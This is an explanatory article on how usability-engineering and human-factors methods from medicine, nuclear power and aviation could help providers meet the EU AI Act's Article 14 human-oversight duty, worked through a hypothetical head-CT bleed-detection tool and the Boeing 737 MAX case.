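# Usability engineering and human-factors standards as models for designing AI systems that people can oversee

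## The oversight duty and the standards that could help meet it

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch the system while it is in use and can correct or stop it when it goes wrong. In the European Union, the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires this for "high-risk" systems, which include AI in regulated products such as medical devices and AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. The duty falls first on the provider, the organisation that develops or commissions a system and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer, such as a hospital or a bank, uses the system under its own authority and assigns overseers to monitor it and intervene when necessary.

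How well overseers can do this job depends heavily on how easy the system's design makes it to oversee, or its overseeability. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to build in overseeability but gives them no design method. For example, it doesn't explain how to find out whether a tired radiologist notices a wrong output, or how many warnings one person can handle in an hour. Medicine, aviation, nuclear power and the process industries have worked on such questions for decades, because they too put people in charge of machines that mostly run themselves. Their common approach is usability engineering, also known as human factors engineering, which is a documented process for designing and testing a product so that its intended users can use it safely.

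### What Article 14 requires of providers

The 2026 amendments to the Act did not change the wording of Article 14, as the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* shows. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", which makes the interface part of the legal requirement. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, especially risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and robustness. Oversight is therefore a poor substitute for meeting those requirements.

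Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, where technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second person check certain outputs. Either kind may be enough on its own. For remote biometric identification, a further paragraph requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

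Paragraph 4, the core of the article, lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do. A hypothetical example can illustrate them: software that reads head CT scans and flags those that may show bleeding for a radiologist to check.

- (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". The radiologist should know, say, that the tool is weak on very small bleeds, and should be able to notice if flags dry up after the hospital changes its scanner.
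- (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. A radiologist who has seen the tool get it right for weeks may look less hard at a scan that it left unflagged.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools are available. A flag might mean "almost certainly a bleed" or only "worth a look", and the radiologist needs to know which.
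- (d) Decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Here that means dismissing a flag, reporting a bleed that the tool missed, or reading without the tool.
- (e) Intervene or interrupt the system through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For the CT tool, a safe state could be the ordinary reading queue with all flags off and no scan lost.

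The qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" applies to the whole list, so a provider can fit each ability to the product. A stop control, for example, matters much more on a surgical robot than on software that only makes suggestions. The qualifier also leaves room for a minimal reading. The article sets no number for how quickly an overseer must be able to react or what share of wrong outputs overseers should catch, and it doesn't define "effectively". Point (b) is especially weak because it requires only that overseers can stay aware of automation bias. A provider could try to meet it with a paragraph in the manual, although a person can know about a bias and still fall for it.

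### When the duty applies, and how the law treats medical devices

Article 14 is law but does not yet bind anyone. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect a few days earlier and postponed it. The high-risk requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the EU safety laws in Annex I. The legislators said they postponed the requirements because standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up.

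If the first unit of a given type and model lawfully reached the market before the relevant date, the provider can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, even without such a change.

Medical devices are the hardest legal case, and they matter here because medicine has the most developed usability standard. Annex I of the AI Act divides the product laws into two sections. A high-risk system under a Section A law must meet the requirements of both the AI Act and the product law. Under a Section B law, almost none of the AI Act applies, and the product law must include equivalent requirements of its own. The Omnibus moved only machinery from Section A to Section B. The regulations for medical devices in general (the MDR) and laboratory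 diagnostics (the IVDR) stayed in Section A, so Article 14 will apply to high-risk AI in medical devices from August 2028.

By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must adopt secondary legislation specifying where it will limit particular duties for Annex I products. It may limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15, which include human oversight, and in Articles 17 to 25, but only where a Section A law already gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. Providers may also include AI-specific risks in the risk and quality management that product law already requires of them, and the Commission must give them guidance on doing so.

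A separate reform of the device regulations, which the Commission proposed on 16 December 2025, would go much further. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) includes a change to the list in Annex I of the AI Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) describes this as making the device rules the primary framework. *EU AI Act and MDR regulate AI-enabled devices*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, concludes that the AI Act would largely stop applying to AI medical devices. According to the industry association MedTech Europe, Parliament had sought something similar for all the product laws during the Omnibus negotiations, but the Council's preference for parallel requirements won. The association then called the device reform the "critical vehicle" for its concerns.

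That reform is still a proposal. Parliament's public health committee voted on it on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On the same day, TÜV-Verband, the association of German technical inspection bodies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members test products, so they have an interest in more testing. The full Parliament is expected to vote in early 2027, according to a note by the Council of the EU (2026).

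A company designing an AI device today therefore does not know whether Article 14 will bind it directly in 2028. Hogan Lovells advises designing for the Act's oversight requirements anyway, because it expects oversight to remain a core principle for such devices even if the reform passes. The advice also seems sound because a manufacturer cannot easily add an override control or a clearer display to a finished product, and the device regulations require safe use whatever happens to the AI Act.

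### The draft oversight standard and four older sources of method

European standards bodies are writing a standard, prEN 18229-3, to fill in the detail of Article 14. The draft went to public enquiry in summer 2026. The British version, BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), came out on 30 July, and the German version, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), followed on 7 August. The German enquiry ran until 7 October, and DIN lists the document as a draft. Some of its clause titles would be familiar to people who have worked on control rooms, such as "Reaction timeframe", "Overload and conflict" and "Safe state transition". Another clause, "Testing for automation bias", goes beyond the awareness of that bias that Article 14 requires. But according to the table of contents, the clauses on testing and on overload and conflict each take up less than a page, so providers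 will still have to find the actual methods elsewhere. The draft also has no special legal force yet, because conformity with a European standard gives a product a presumption of conformity with the law only once the EU has cited that standard in its Official Journal, according to the catalogue entry for a sister standard, SIST's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

Four older bodies of practice can supply much of what is missing. Medical usability engineering, whose main standard is IEC 62366-1, grew out of investigations into deaths and injuries from devices such as infusion pumps. The devices often worked as built, but clinicians misread them or set them wrongly. Control-room design became a separate discipline in nuclear power after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where operators misjudged the state of the reactor partly because of misleading instruments. Rules for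 certifying cockpits against human error followed airliner accidents in the 1990s in which crews lost track of what the automatic flight systems were doing. Alarm management took shape in refineries and chemical plants after accidents such as the 1994 explosion at Milford Haven in Wales, where alarms had been coming faster than operators could handle them before the blast.

The four traditions differ in vocabulary and legal force, but engineers in all of them treat a mistake that many competent people make as a design fault. This attitude applies easily to AI, but some of the techniques are harder to apply because they require knowledge about the machine that an AI provider may not have.

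### How a learned system differs from the equipment behind these methods

An engineer designing the pressure alarm on an infusion pump writes a rule that stops the motor and sounds the alarm if the pressure in the line passes a set limit. Colleagues can read the rule, test the pump just below and just above the limit, and consider what happens if each part fails. The list of possible failures will be long, but a careful team can come close to completing it.

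To build a model that detects bleeding on CT scans, developers collect many scans that radiologists have labelled instead of writing such a rule. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers match the labels well enough. Developers can measure how often the model is right on test scans, but they usually cannot point to a line of code that made it flag one scan and pass over another. If a hospital's patients or scanners differ from those in the data, the measured accuracy may not hold there.

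The output of a model of this sort is also different. It is typically a score between 0 and 1, and the provider sets a threshold above which a score becomes a flag. If the scores are well calibrated, about seventy of every hundred scans with a score of 0.7 show a bleed and thirty do not. A model that flags those thirty scans is working as specified, whereas a pump that sounds its alarm at normal pressure is broken and a technician can repair it. The model's overseer therefore sees wrong outputs during normal operation, with no fault signal to distinguish them from correct ones.

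Finally, a provider cannot fully list a learned system's errors in advance. Some are foreseeable, such as mistaking calcium deposits for blood, or errors caused by blur from a patient who moved or metal left by earlier surgery. But a model may also have learned to rely on an accidental, unnoticed feature of its training scans, and it may fail wherever that feature is missing. In the recitals to the 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council name "unpredictable model behaviour" and lack of transparency among the risks specific to AI that the high-risk requirements address. Point (a) of Article 14(4) rests on the same view, since it requires that overseers be able to detect *unexpected* performance, which includes errors the provider did not list.

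Learned systems differ from conventional products in degree, since ordinary software also contains undiscovered bugs, sensors give noisy readings, and plant operators have always dealt with false alarms. But a pump manufacturer can establish a good deal by analysing the design before anyone uses the product, while the provider of a learned system has to rely more on measurement, on real cases and with real overseers, and has to keep measuring after release.

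### The CT tool in numbers

In the CT example, the company that sells the tool under its own brand is normally the provider, even if another firm trained the model, and the hospital is the deployer, as Hogan Lovells explains for AI medical devices generally. The radiologist is the overseer.

Suppose the tool reads 1,000 head CT scans a week and 100 of them (10%) show a bleed. Sensitivity is the share of scans *with* a bleed that the tool flags, and specificity is the share of scans *without* a bleed that it leaves unflagged. Suppose both are 90%.

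| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No bleed | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The tool gives the right answer on 900 of the 1,000 scans, but only half of its flags are correct. Healthy scans outnumber bleeds nine to one, so a 10% error rate on healthy scans produces as many flags as a 90% detection rate on bleeds. Over a seven-day week, the radiologist sees about 26 flags a day, 13 of them false.

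The two kinds of error make very different demands on the radiologist. After a false flag, the radiologist opens the scan, finds no blood and dismisses the flag, which is the override in point (d). A missed bleed produces no signal. Bleeds are present in 10 of the 820 unflagged scans, and to catch them the radiologist has to keep searching scans that the tool has passed over, nearly all of which are clear. For missed bleeds, the provider's work on points (a) and (b) matters more than any button.

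Chance makes the monitoring even harder. With 100 bleeds a week and a true miss rate of 10%, weekly misses will commonly range from about 4 to 16, so one bad week is weak evidence that the tool has got worse. The provider's own figures are uncertain for the same reason. If its tool caught 90 of 100 bleeds in testing, the provider could claim only that the true sensitivity is probably between about 83% and 94%.

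## Defining the overseer's job and the time it takes

"A radiologist oversees the tool" is too vague to design for. It leaves open which outputs the radiologist checks, how soon, with what information and alongside what other work. People left to decide this themselves may try to check everything. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked computer scientists and psychologists to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds an answer. They often tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. In the discussions afterwards, one of the four main things they wanted was a clear understanding of their role and tasks. This was a small study of one short task, but a hospital that tells its radiologists only to "oversee"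 the CT tool would leave them similarly unclear about their job.

### The use specification

Medical usability engineering under IEC 62366-1 begins with a use specification, a record of who will use a product, for what, where and how, as the contents of IEC's *Medical devices* (2020) show. According to Jama Software's *What Is IEC 62366?*, a software vendor's guide, the specification covers the medical indication, the patient population, the part of the body, the users' assumed training and abilities, the use environment and the operating principle. The US device regulator's guidance, FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), is organized around similar headings of users, uses and use environments.

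For the CT tool, the core of a use specification might read:

> The tool helps radiologists find acute bleeding on head CT scans of adults in emergency care. It is not for children or for patients with recent head surgery. Its users are qualified radiologists and, at night, trainees working alone. They read scans in a dim room, with frequent phone calls and two other programs open. The tool gives each scan a score from 0 to 1 and flags scans above a fixed threshold.

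A trainee alone at night cannot ask a colleague whether a flag looks odd, so the interface has to offer more help than a daytime user would need. A learned system needs a fuller entry under "operating principle" than a pump does. The provider should add which patients and scanners the training data covered and how often the model misses bleeds or raises false flags, because those facts determine what the overseer will have to catch.

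### From functions to staff

A use specification describes people and their setting, but not what they have to do. Nuclear engineers have a longer procedure for working that out. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses its *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711) to review the human-factors work behind a plant's design. The model has twelve elements and runs from the top down. Designers start with the plant's safety goals, derive functions from them, then tasks, then jobs, and only then design the displays and controls. Four of the early elements define the operators' job.

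| Element | What it produces | How it might read for the CT tool |
|---|---|---|
| Operating experience review | Known problems with earlier designs, and how the new design deals with them | Users of the previous version ignored flags on patients with recent head surgery, because most were false. The new version excludes these scans. |
| Functional analysis and allocation | The functions that the safety goals require, and who or what performs each | The tool orders the reading queue. The radiologist diagnoses every scan, flagged or not. |
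| Task analysis | The tasks, with the information, controls, time and people that each one needs | To check a flag, one radiologist opens the scan, examines the marked region, compares earlier scans and accepts or dismisses the flag. Time: three minutes. |
| Staffing and qualifications | The number of staff, their qualifications and their assigned tasks | One radiologist per shift, with a second on call when flags pile up. |

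The operating experience review is useful even to a provider with no earlier product. The NRC expects designers to interview plant staff and, when a technology is new to the plant, to study other facilities that use it. An AI provider could interview radiologists who work with competitors' tools.

Functional analysis is harder to transfer. For each high-level function, designers have to identify its purpose, the conditions that require it, and the readings that show whether it is available, running, achieving its purpose and ready to stop. In a reactor, a water level returning to normal shows that a function is achieving its purpose. In the CT example, one function is catching the bleeds that the tool misses. No reading on the radiologist's screen shows whether this function is achieving its purpose, because nobody knows how many bleeds remain among the unflagged scans. The provider has to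 create one, for instance by having a second radiologist read a sample of those scans.

Function allocation means deciding which functions go to people, which to the machine and which to both. The NRC describes a range from manual control to full automation, which includes shared operation, operation by consent (the machine takes over when a person tells it to) and operation by exception (the machine acts alone except in predefined situations). The allocation depends on how people use a product as well as on its software. If a hospital stopped reading the scans its CT model didn't flag, the same software would go from helping with diagnosis to clearing 820 patients a week by itself.

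Reasons to automate a function include the need for a very fast response, constant repetition or very precise control. Reasons to leave it to people include the need for judgement and the need to keep them involved enough to take over. Designers must count monitoring the automation as work. They must also add up all the duties they give people, because duties that are reasonable individually may be too much together.

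### Separating the task from its oversight

The radiologist in the CT example both uses the tool and oversees it, so the two jobs are easy to confuse. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates them into a task layer and an oversight layer, and uses a head CT tool as one of its worked examples. The task layer contains the diagnosis, the tool, the clinicians who use it and the hospital's protocols. The oversight layer contains the people who monitor all of this and intervene, with their own technology, authority and working time. The layers describe roles, so the same radiologist can do the task when diagnosing a bleed and oversee the tool when noticing that a flag is wrong and overriding it.

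Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight by timescale. In real-time oversight, the reporting radiologist corrects a wrong output before it harms the patient. In systemic oversight, senior radiologists, safety staff and system designers look for patterns across many cases, perhaps weekly or monthly. They might notice a jump in false flags after a software update, and they can suspend the model's use or have it retrained. Separately, compliance officers and regulators enforce legal and contractual duties.

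A provider needs to write separate job descriptions for real-time and systemic oversight. No individual radiologist could tell from daily work that the tool's miss rate had risen by half, but someone with several months of pooled results might. The job descriptions must also specify whom a radiologist should tell about anything odd, and give that person the authority to act.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and completed it for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring example exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. This suggests that the template can reveal gaps in a written oversight plan, but Gaube and colleagues did not test whether overseers working under such a plan catch more errors.

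### Reviewing everything, responding to alerts or auditing afterwards

The provider then has to decide whether the overseer reviews every output, responds only to alerts, or audits a sample afterwards. According to DIN, the draft European oversight standard has clauses on the similar categories of continuous monitoring, alert-triggered intervention and retrospective review. The table compares the options for the CT tool's 1,000 weekly scans, assuming that the radiologist takes three minutes per scan and recognises every bleed.

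| Option | Scans read | Hours a week | Bleeds reached, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every scan | 1,000 | 50 | 100 |
| Review flagged scans only | 180 | 9 | 90 |
| Audit 100 random unflagged scans | 100 | 5 | About 1 |

Reviewing the flagged scans takes six minutes of reading for each bleed found, but it cannot find the 10 bleeds that were not flagged, however carefully the radiologist works. Finding those means reading the other 820 scans, which takes 41 hours, or about four hours per bleed. A hospital manager will see those 41 hours as time that could be saved, so the provider should state plainly that they are needed to find the 10 unflagged bleeds.

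Full review makes most sense when a wrong output could do serious, irreversible harm and nothing else would catch the error. Its weakness is that people are poor at staying vigilant through long stretches in which almost nothing happens, and only about one unflagged scan in 80 shows a bleed.

Having the overseer respond to alerts suits a system that processes far more cases than people could read, provided that the errors worth catching trigger an alert. The CT tool does not meet this condition, because a bleed it misses triggers no alert. Alerts can also arrive faster than one person can handle them, which is itself a design problem.

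An audit usually comes too late for the patient, although it may be enough where a decision is easy to reverse, such as how to sort a document. It is mainly useful for systemic oversight, because it is the only one of the three that measures the tool's misses with little work. But the results build up slowly. Auditing 100 unflagged scans a week would find an average of 1.2 missed bleeds, and none in about one week in four.

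For the CT tool, a combination seems best. Radiologists keep reading every scan but read the flagged ones first, and a second reader audits a sample so the hospital learns how often the tool and the first reader both miss something.

### The time budget

Real-time oversight works only if the overseer can finish before the harm occurs. Nuclear designers check this with a time budget for the human actions that matter most to safety. They first establish the *time available* by analysing how the plant would behave in a given accident. They then estimate the *time required* from a written sequence of steps, which has to include mental ones such as diagnosing the problem and choosing a response. The plan is feasible if

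time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + margin ≤ time available.

The NRC's conditions make it harder for designers to reach a convenient estimate. They may count only the alarms, displays and controls that would still work in that accident. If the response needs extra staff, they must include the time it takes to call them in. They must also assess the uncertainty in their estimates, limit bias when they rely on expert judgement, and justify the margin. They can draw on interviews, past events, mock-ups of the controls or computer models of human behaviour.

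Suppose the hospital's doctors decide that the emergency team must hear about a bleed within 60 minutes of the scan. During the day, a radiologist might take up to 10 minutes to notice a flag, 3 to read the scan and decide, and 5 to reach the team by phone. That makes 18 minutes, with 42 to spare. At night, a trainee who also covers another hospital might take 45 minutes to get to the flag, which brings the total to 53. A second flagged patient would need another 8 minutes, and only 7 remain. These totals show that the night shift needs more staff or a louder signal, which would not be obvious from the tool's accuracy.

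When the tool misses a bleed, the time to notice it is however long the scan waits in the ordinary queue. A four-hour wait would exceed the time budget before anyone opened the scan. The tool may also lengthen that wait, because each day it puts about 77 minutes of reading flagged scans ahead of the unflagged ones.

A time budget can also be set only for an accident that someone has anticipated. Nuclear engineers can calculate how quickly a reactor would lose cooling water after a particular pipe breaks. An AI provider can do something similar for foreseeable errors, but it cannot calculate the time available for an error that nobody has thought of, because it has no scenario to analyze.

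### The Boeing 737 MAX

The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX assumed that pilots would respond quickly, without testing this under realistic conditions. The aircraft's automatic MCAS function moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had assessed the risk of MCAS activating by mistake.

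According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the problem and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately relieve the force on the controls and follow memorised procedures. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, permitted these assumptions. Boeing classified the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". Its pilots tried the failure in a simulator, but Boeing reproduced only the movement of the tail, without the faulty sensor that could cause it or the other warnings that sensor would set off.

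The crews of Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, faced all of these at once. On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. MCAS then pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The pilots corrected it, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. Later in the flight this cycle repeated more than 20 times in six minutes, until the crew no longer fully countered it. On the Ethiopian flight, the sensors differed by 59 degrees. The crew apparently did use the switches that disconnect the automatic movement, but the aircraft was still out of balance and they had to keep pulling on the controls. The flight data suggest that the automatic movement was connected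 again about 32 seconds before impact, and MCAS activated once more. The two crashes killed 346 people.

A different crew had met the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. That captain realised the aircraft was repeatedly pushing its own nose down, used the switches and landed safely. The response Boeing relied on was therefore possible, but only one of three crews completed it. The NTSB was working from preliminary accident reports and noted that training and experience also affect how pilots respond. Its criticism of the assessment holds however much each factor contributed, because Boeing had not examined how several simultaneous warnings would affect pilots' ability to recognise the problem and choose the right procedure. A time budget would have required Boeing to specify the response time in seconds instead of using the word "immediate".

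The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. Two of them, one for the 737 MAX and one for all other US-certified transport aircraft, concerned manufacturers that assume pilots will respond to a failure immediately and correctly. The NTSB wanted these manufacturers to consider every warning that could accompany the failure, and to change the design, procedures or training where needed. It also asked the FAA to alert foreign regulators, develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots, and build those methods into certification. The last two recommendations called for standards for cockpit systems that help pilots see which action to take first, and for a requirement to install such systems.

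An AI provider can apply the first of these directly. If the CT tool's time budget assumes that a trainee reacts to a flag within 10 minutes, the provider should test whether trainees do so when the phone is ringing and several flags are waiting.

### When nobody can respond in time

MCAS left pilots about five seconds between pushes, and many AI systems leave much less time. An AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions on its own, can delete a file or send a payment in a fraction of a second, which is too fast for human judgement whatever the interface. According to DIN, the draft European standard has a clause for such cases, titled "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention".

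An overseer can also run out of time when supervising many agents. Suppose each agent needs a decision every 20 minutes on average, and each decision takes three minutes. Three agents keep the overseer busy 45% of the time. If requests arrive at random and the agents keep working while they wait, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of just over one minute. With six agents, the overseer is busy 90% of the time and the average wait rises to more than 13 minutes. A manager might think the overseer has 10% of the day to spare, but harm that takes ten minutes to develop would often happen before the overseer looked. Agents that interact are harder still to oversee, because their combined behaviour can be hard to interpret. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight of such systems may be infeasible, and suggest that the systems may need guardrails set before deployment.

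Psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) argues that designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator must also monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Designers do not choose these duties to suit people. People are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and taking over calls for skills that fade without practice. Also, if a company installs a machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has little basis for deciding when it is wrong. Gaube and colleagues see the same danger in AI, where reliance on a system can erode the expertise needed to oversee it.

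Bainbridge's argument is a reason not to add a human overseer just because the designers have run out of other ideas. If the overseer needs more time than is available, or would have no way to notice the error, the provider should first try to change those conditions. It could delay an agent's payments until someone approves them, make actions reversible, or add a signal that something is wrong. If none of this works, the provider should rely on a technical safeguard instead of a person, such as a fixed spending limit, a restriction on which files an agent can reach, or an automatic shutdown. Boeing did this after the first crash by developing a software update with additional layers of protection against MCAS errors. If no technical safeguard is good enough either, the provider should not release the system for that use. When technical safeguards are used, people's remaining work is mostly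 systemic oversight, such as setting the limits and checking that they hold.

To help with the bleeds the CT tool misses, the software that manages the reading queue could move any scan to the top once it has waited 45 minutes, whatever score the tool gave it. Reading the scan takes another 3 minutes and making the call takes 5, for a total of 53 minutes, within the limit of 60. The rule doesn't depend on anyone suspecting an error, but the hospital still needs enough radiologists to read the scans when they reach the top.

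## Finding the ways oversight can go wrong

The time budget for the CT tool assumes that a radiologist sees the flag, understands it and acts correctly. Each of these can fail, and clause 5 of IEC 62366-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's usability engineering standard for medical devices, gives a procedure for working out how before the final user tests. After writing the use specification, the manufacturer follows clauses 5.2 to 5.5 to identify the mistakes people could make with the features of the interface, then identify scenarios that could harm someone, and finally choose which scenarios to include in the last round of user testing. Manufacturers may repeat these steps or change their order.

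The work is part of a broader risk analysis under ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, and it covers every source of harm, including broken parts and faulty software. IEC 62366-1 adds detail on how people use the device.

### From interface features to use errors

In clause 5.2, the manufacturer identifies the features of the user interface that could affect safety. IEC defines the interface as every means by which the user and the device interact, including sounds and the instructions for use. ISO/TR 24971, a companion report to ISO 14971, lists questions that help identify these features. For the CT tool, they would include the flag, the score, the marked region, the scan's place in the queue and the button for dismissing a flag. They would also include the absence of a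 flag, from which radiologists may draw a conclusion on 820 scans a week. A team could easily forget this feature because nothing on the screen represents it.

The manufacturer then works out which use errors these features could lead to, given the users and setting described in the use specification. A use error is an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. Users may not realise they have made one. The term does not imply that the user is at fault, since a use error can come from a poor match between the user, the interface, the task and the surroundings.

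A systematic way to search is to take each task from the task analysis and ask how the user's perception, understanding or action could fail. Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device manufacturers, recommends this model for risk analysis, and IEC 62366-1 includes a version of it. Suppose a radiologist dismisses a flag on a scan that does show a bleed. There are at least three possible explanations:

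- Perception: the radiologist never saw the bleed, because the coloured marker covered it.
- Understanding: the radiologist saw a bright spot but took it for a calcium deposit.
- Action: the radiologist meant to accept the flag and hit the button next to it.

The software's log would record the same click in all three cases, but each needs a different remedy. Replacing the solid marker with a thin outline would help with the first, showing an earlier scan alongside the current one would help with the second, and adding an undo button would help with the third. To tell the cases apart, the provider has to watch users and talk to them as well as count their clicks. For an infusion pump, many of the entries would concern actions, such as typing 50 instead of 5.0. An overseer's action is often a single click, so most of the entries for an AI system will probably concern perception and understanding.

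### From hazards to scenarios

Clause 5.3 requires identifying the known and foreseeable hazards and hazardous situations. In ISO 14971, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one that exposes people to it. The CT tool never touches a patient, so its main hazard is wrong or late information. The hazardous situation is a patient with a bleed who waits untreated because the bleed is missing from the report, and the harm is brain damage or death. IEC's *Amendment 1* (2020) counts the loss of clinical performance among the hazards, so the scheme covers a product that harms people only through information. But ISO 14971 covers harm to health, property and the environment, so a provider whose system threatens fundamental rights would need a longer list.

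The AI Act offers limited help in filling in that list. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) divided the Act's high-risk articles into 87 requirements and found that only 27 directly address AI-specific risks. It derived 40 sources of risk from the Act's text. Those for Article 14(4) include automation bias, overseers who do not understand the system, and missing controls for intervening or stopping. The paper describes its list as a minimum, because the Act leaves providers to identify other foreseeable risks. The list has no entry, for example, for a model whose inputs change after release. All four people who classified the requirements came from the same institution and had similar engineering backgrounds, so lawyers or clinicians might have classified some requirements differently.

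It is hard to say which errors are "foreseeable" in a learned system, because a provider cannot list all of a model's errors in advance. The provider can partly solve this by describing each error by what the overseer sees instead of by its cause. Whatever makes the CT tool miss a bleed, the radiologist sees an unflagged scan with a bleed in it, so one scenario can cover every cause. This works because the tool has few kinds of output, so its only possible errors are to miss a bleed, flag a healthy scan, mark the wrong region, or give no result. The cause still matters for systemic oversight, because ten misses spread over all patients call for a different response from ten misses on one scanner.

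In clause 5.4, the manufacturer combines the use errors and hazards into hazard-related use scenarios. IEC defines a use scenario as a specific sequence of tasks by a specific user in a specific environment, together with the device's response. "The radiologist relies too much on the tool" is therefore too general. A usable scenario would be:

> At 3 a.m., a trainee who is also covering another hospital opens an unflagged scan. The tool has missed a thin bleed along the inside of the skull. Six more scans are waiting and the phone is ringing. The trainee scrolls through the images quickly, sees nothing and reports the scan as clear. The emergency doctor sends the patient home.

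Designers can use the details to decide what to change, and testers can use them to decide what to reproduce. A test in a quiet room with one scan would not reproduce this scenario.

### Six scenarios for the CT tool

| Trigger | Use error | Harm | Design measure | Article 14(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool misses a thin bleed at night and leaves the scan unflagged. | The trainee takes "no flag" to mean "clear", looks only briefly and reports no bleed. | The patient goes home with an untreated bleed. | The screen never shows the word "clear", and the software accepts a report only after the trainee has opened every image. | (b) |
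| After three false flags in a row, the tool correctly flags a faint bleed. | The radiologist dismisses the flag as another false one. | Treatment starts hours late. | The software sends every dismissed flag to a second reader. | (d) |
| The tool flags a scan and shows a score of 0.3. | The radiologist takes the score for the size of the bleed and leaves the scan for later. | The bleed grows while the patient waits. | In place of the score, the screen shows "about 3 in 10 scans like this show a bleed". | (c) |
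| The provider installs a new version overnight. It misses more bleeds on one older scanner. | The radiologists do not notice the change and rely on the tool as before. | Patients from that scanner get late diagnoses for weeks. | The hospital activates each update itself after reading a summary of the changes, and audits more unflagged scans for the first month. | (a) |
| A child's scan reaches the tool, which is only for adults. | The radiologist treats the missing flag as a result. | The child's bleed goes unreported. | The software checks the patient's age, withholds the output and shows "not analysed". | (a), (d) |
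| After a scanner change, the tool flags most scans. | The radiologist closes the tool's window to stop it, but it keeps reordering the queue. | Urgent patients wait behind false flags. | One stop button removes all flags and restores the order of arrival. | (e) |

Making the table tends to expose weak measures. The summary in the fourth row can list only the changes that the provider knows about, and a provider that knew of the problem with the older scanner would presumably have fixed it, so the hospital would have to rely on the audit. If the audit covers 100 unflagged scans a week, it would normally find about 5 missed bleeds in four weeks, and about 10 if the tool's misses doubled. Chance alone could produce part of that difference, so the hospital might need a month or more to notice the change. The measure in the second row would also take up staff time. Radiologists correctly dismiss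 about 90 false flags a week, so a second reader who spent three minutes on each would need four and a half hours.

The second row also shows a gap in the law. Point (d) of Article 14(4) requires that the overseer be able to override the system, but in this scenario overriding it is the mistake. Making flags very easy to dismiss would fit point (d) and make that mistake more likely. Point (b) covers only relying on the system too much, so a provider that used the article's five points as its checklist could miss the opposite error. The list by Schnitzer and colleagues has the same gap, with an entry for automation bias but none for rejecting a correct output.

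IEC says the manufacturer should first make the design itself safe, then add protective measures, and use warnings and training last. Withholding the output on a child's scan is safer than a line about children in the manual, because it works even if nobody has read the manual. If a manufacturer relies on a warning, IEC requires it to establish that the intended users can notice and understand the warning and that the warning supports correct use. A provider that relied on a paragraph about automation bias in the manual would therefore have to find out whether the paragraph works.

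### Choosing the scenarios to test

Clause 5.5 requires the manufacturer to choose the scenarios for the summative evaluation, the final test with users. Under the wording IEC adopted in 2020, the manufacturer can test all the scenarios, a subset chosen by the severity of the possible harm, or a subset chosen by both severity and other circumstances specific to the device and the manufacturer.

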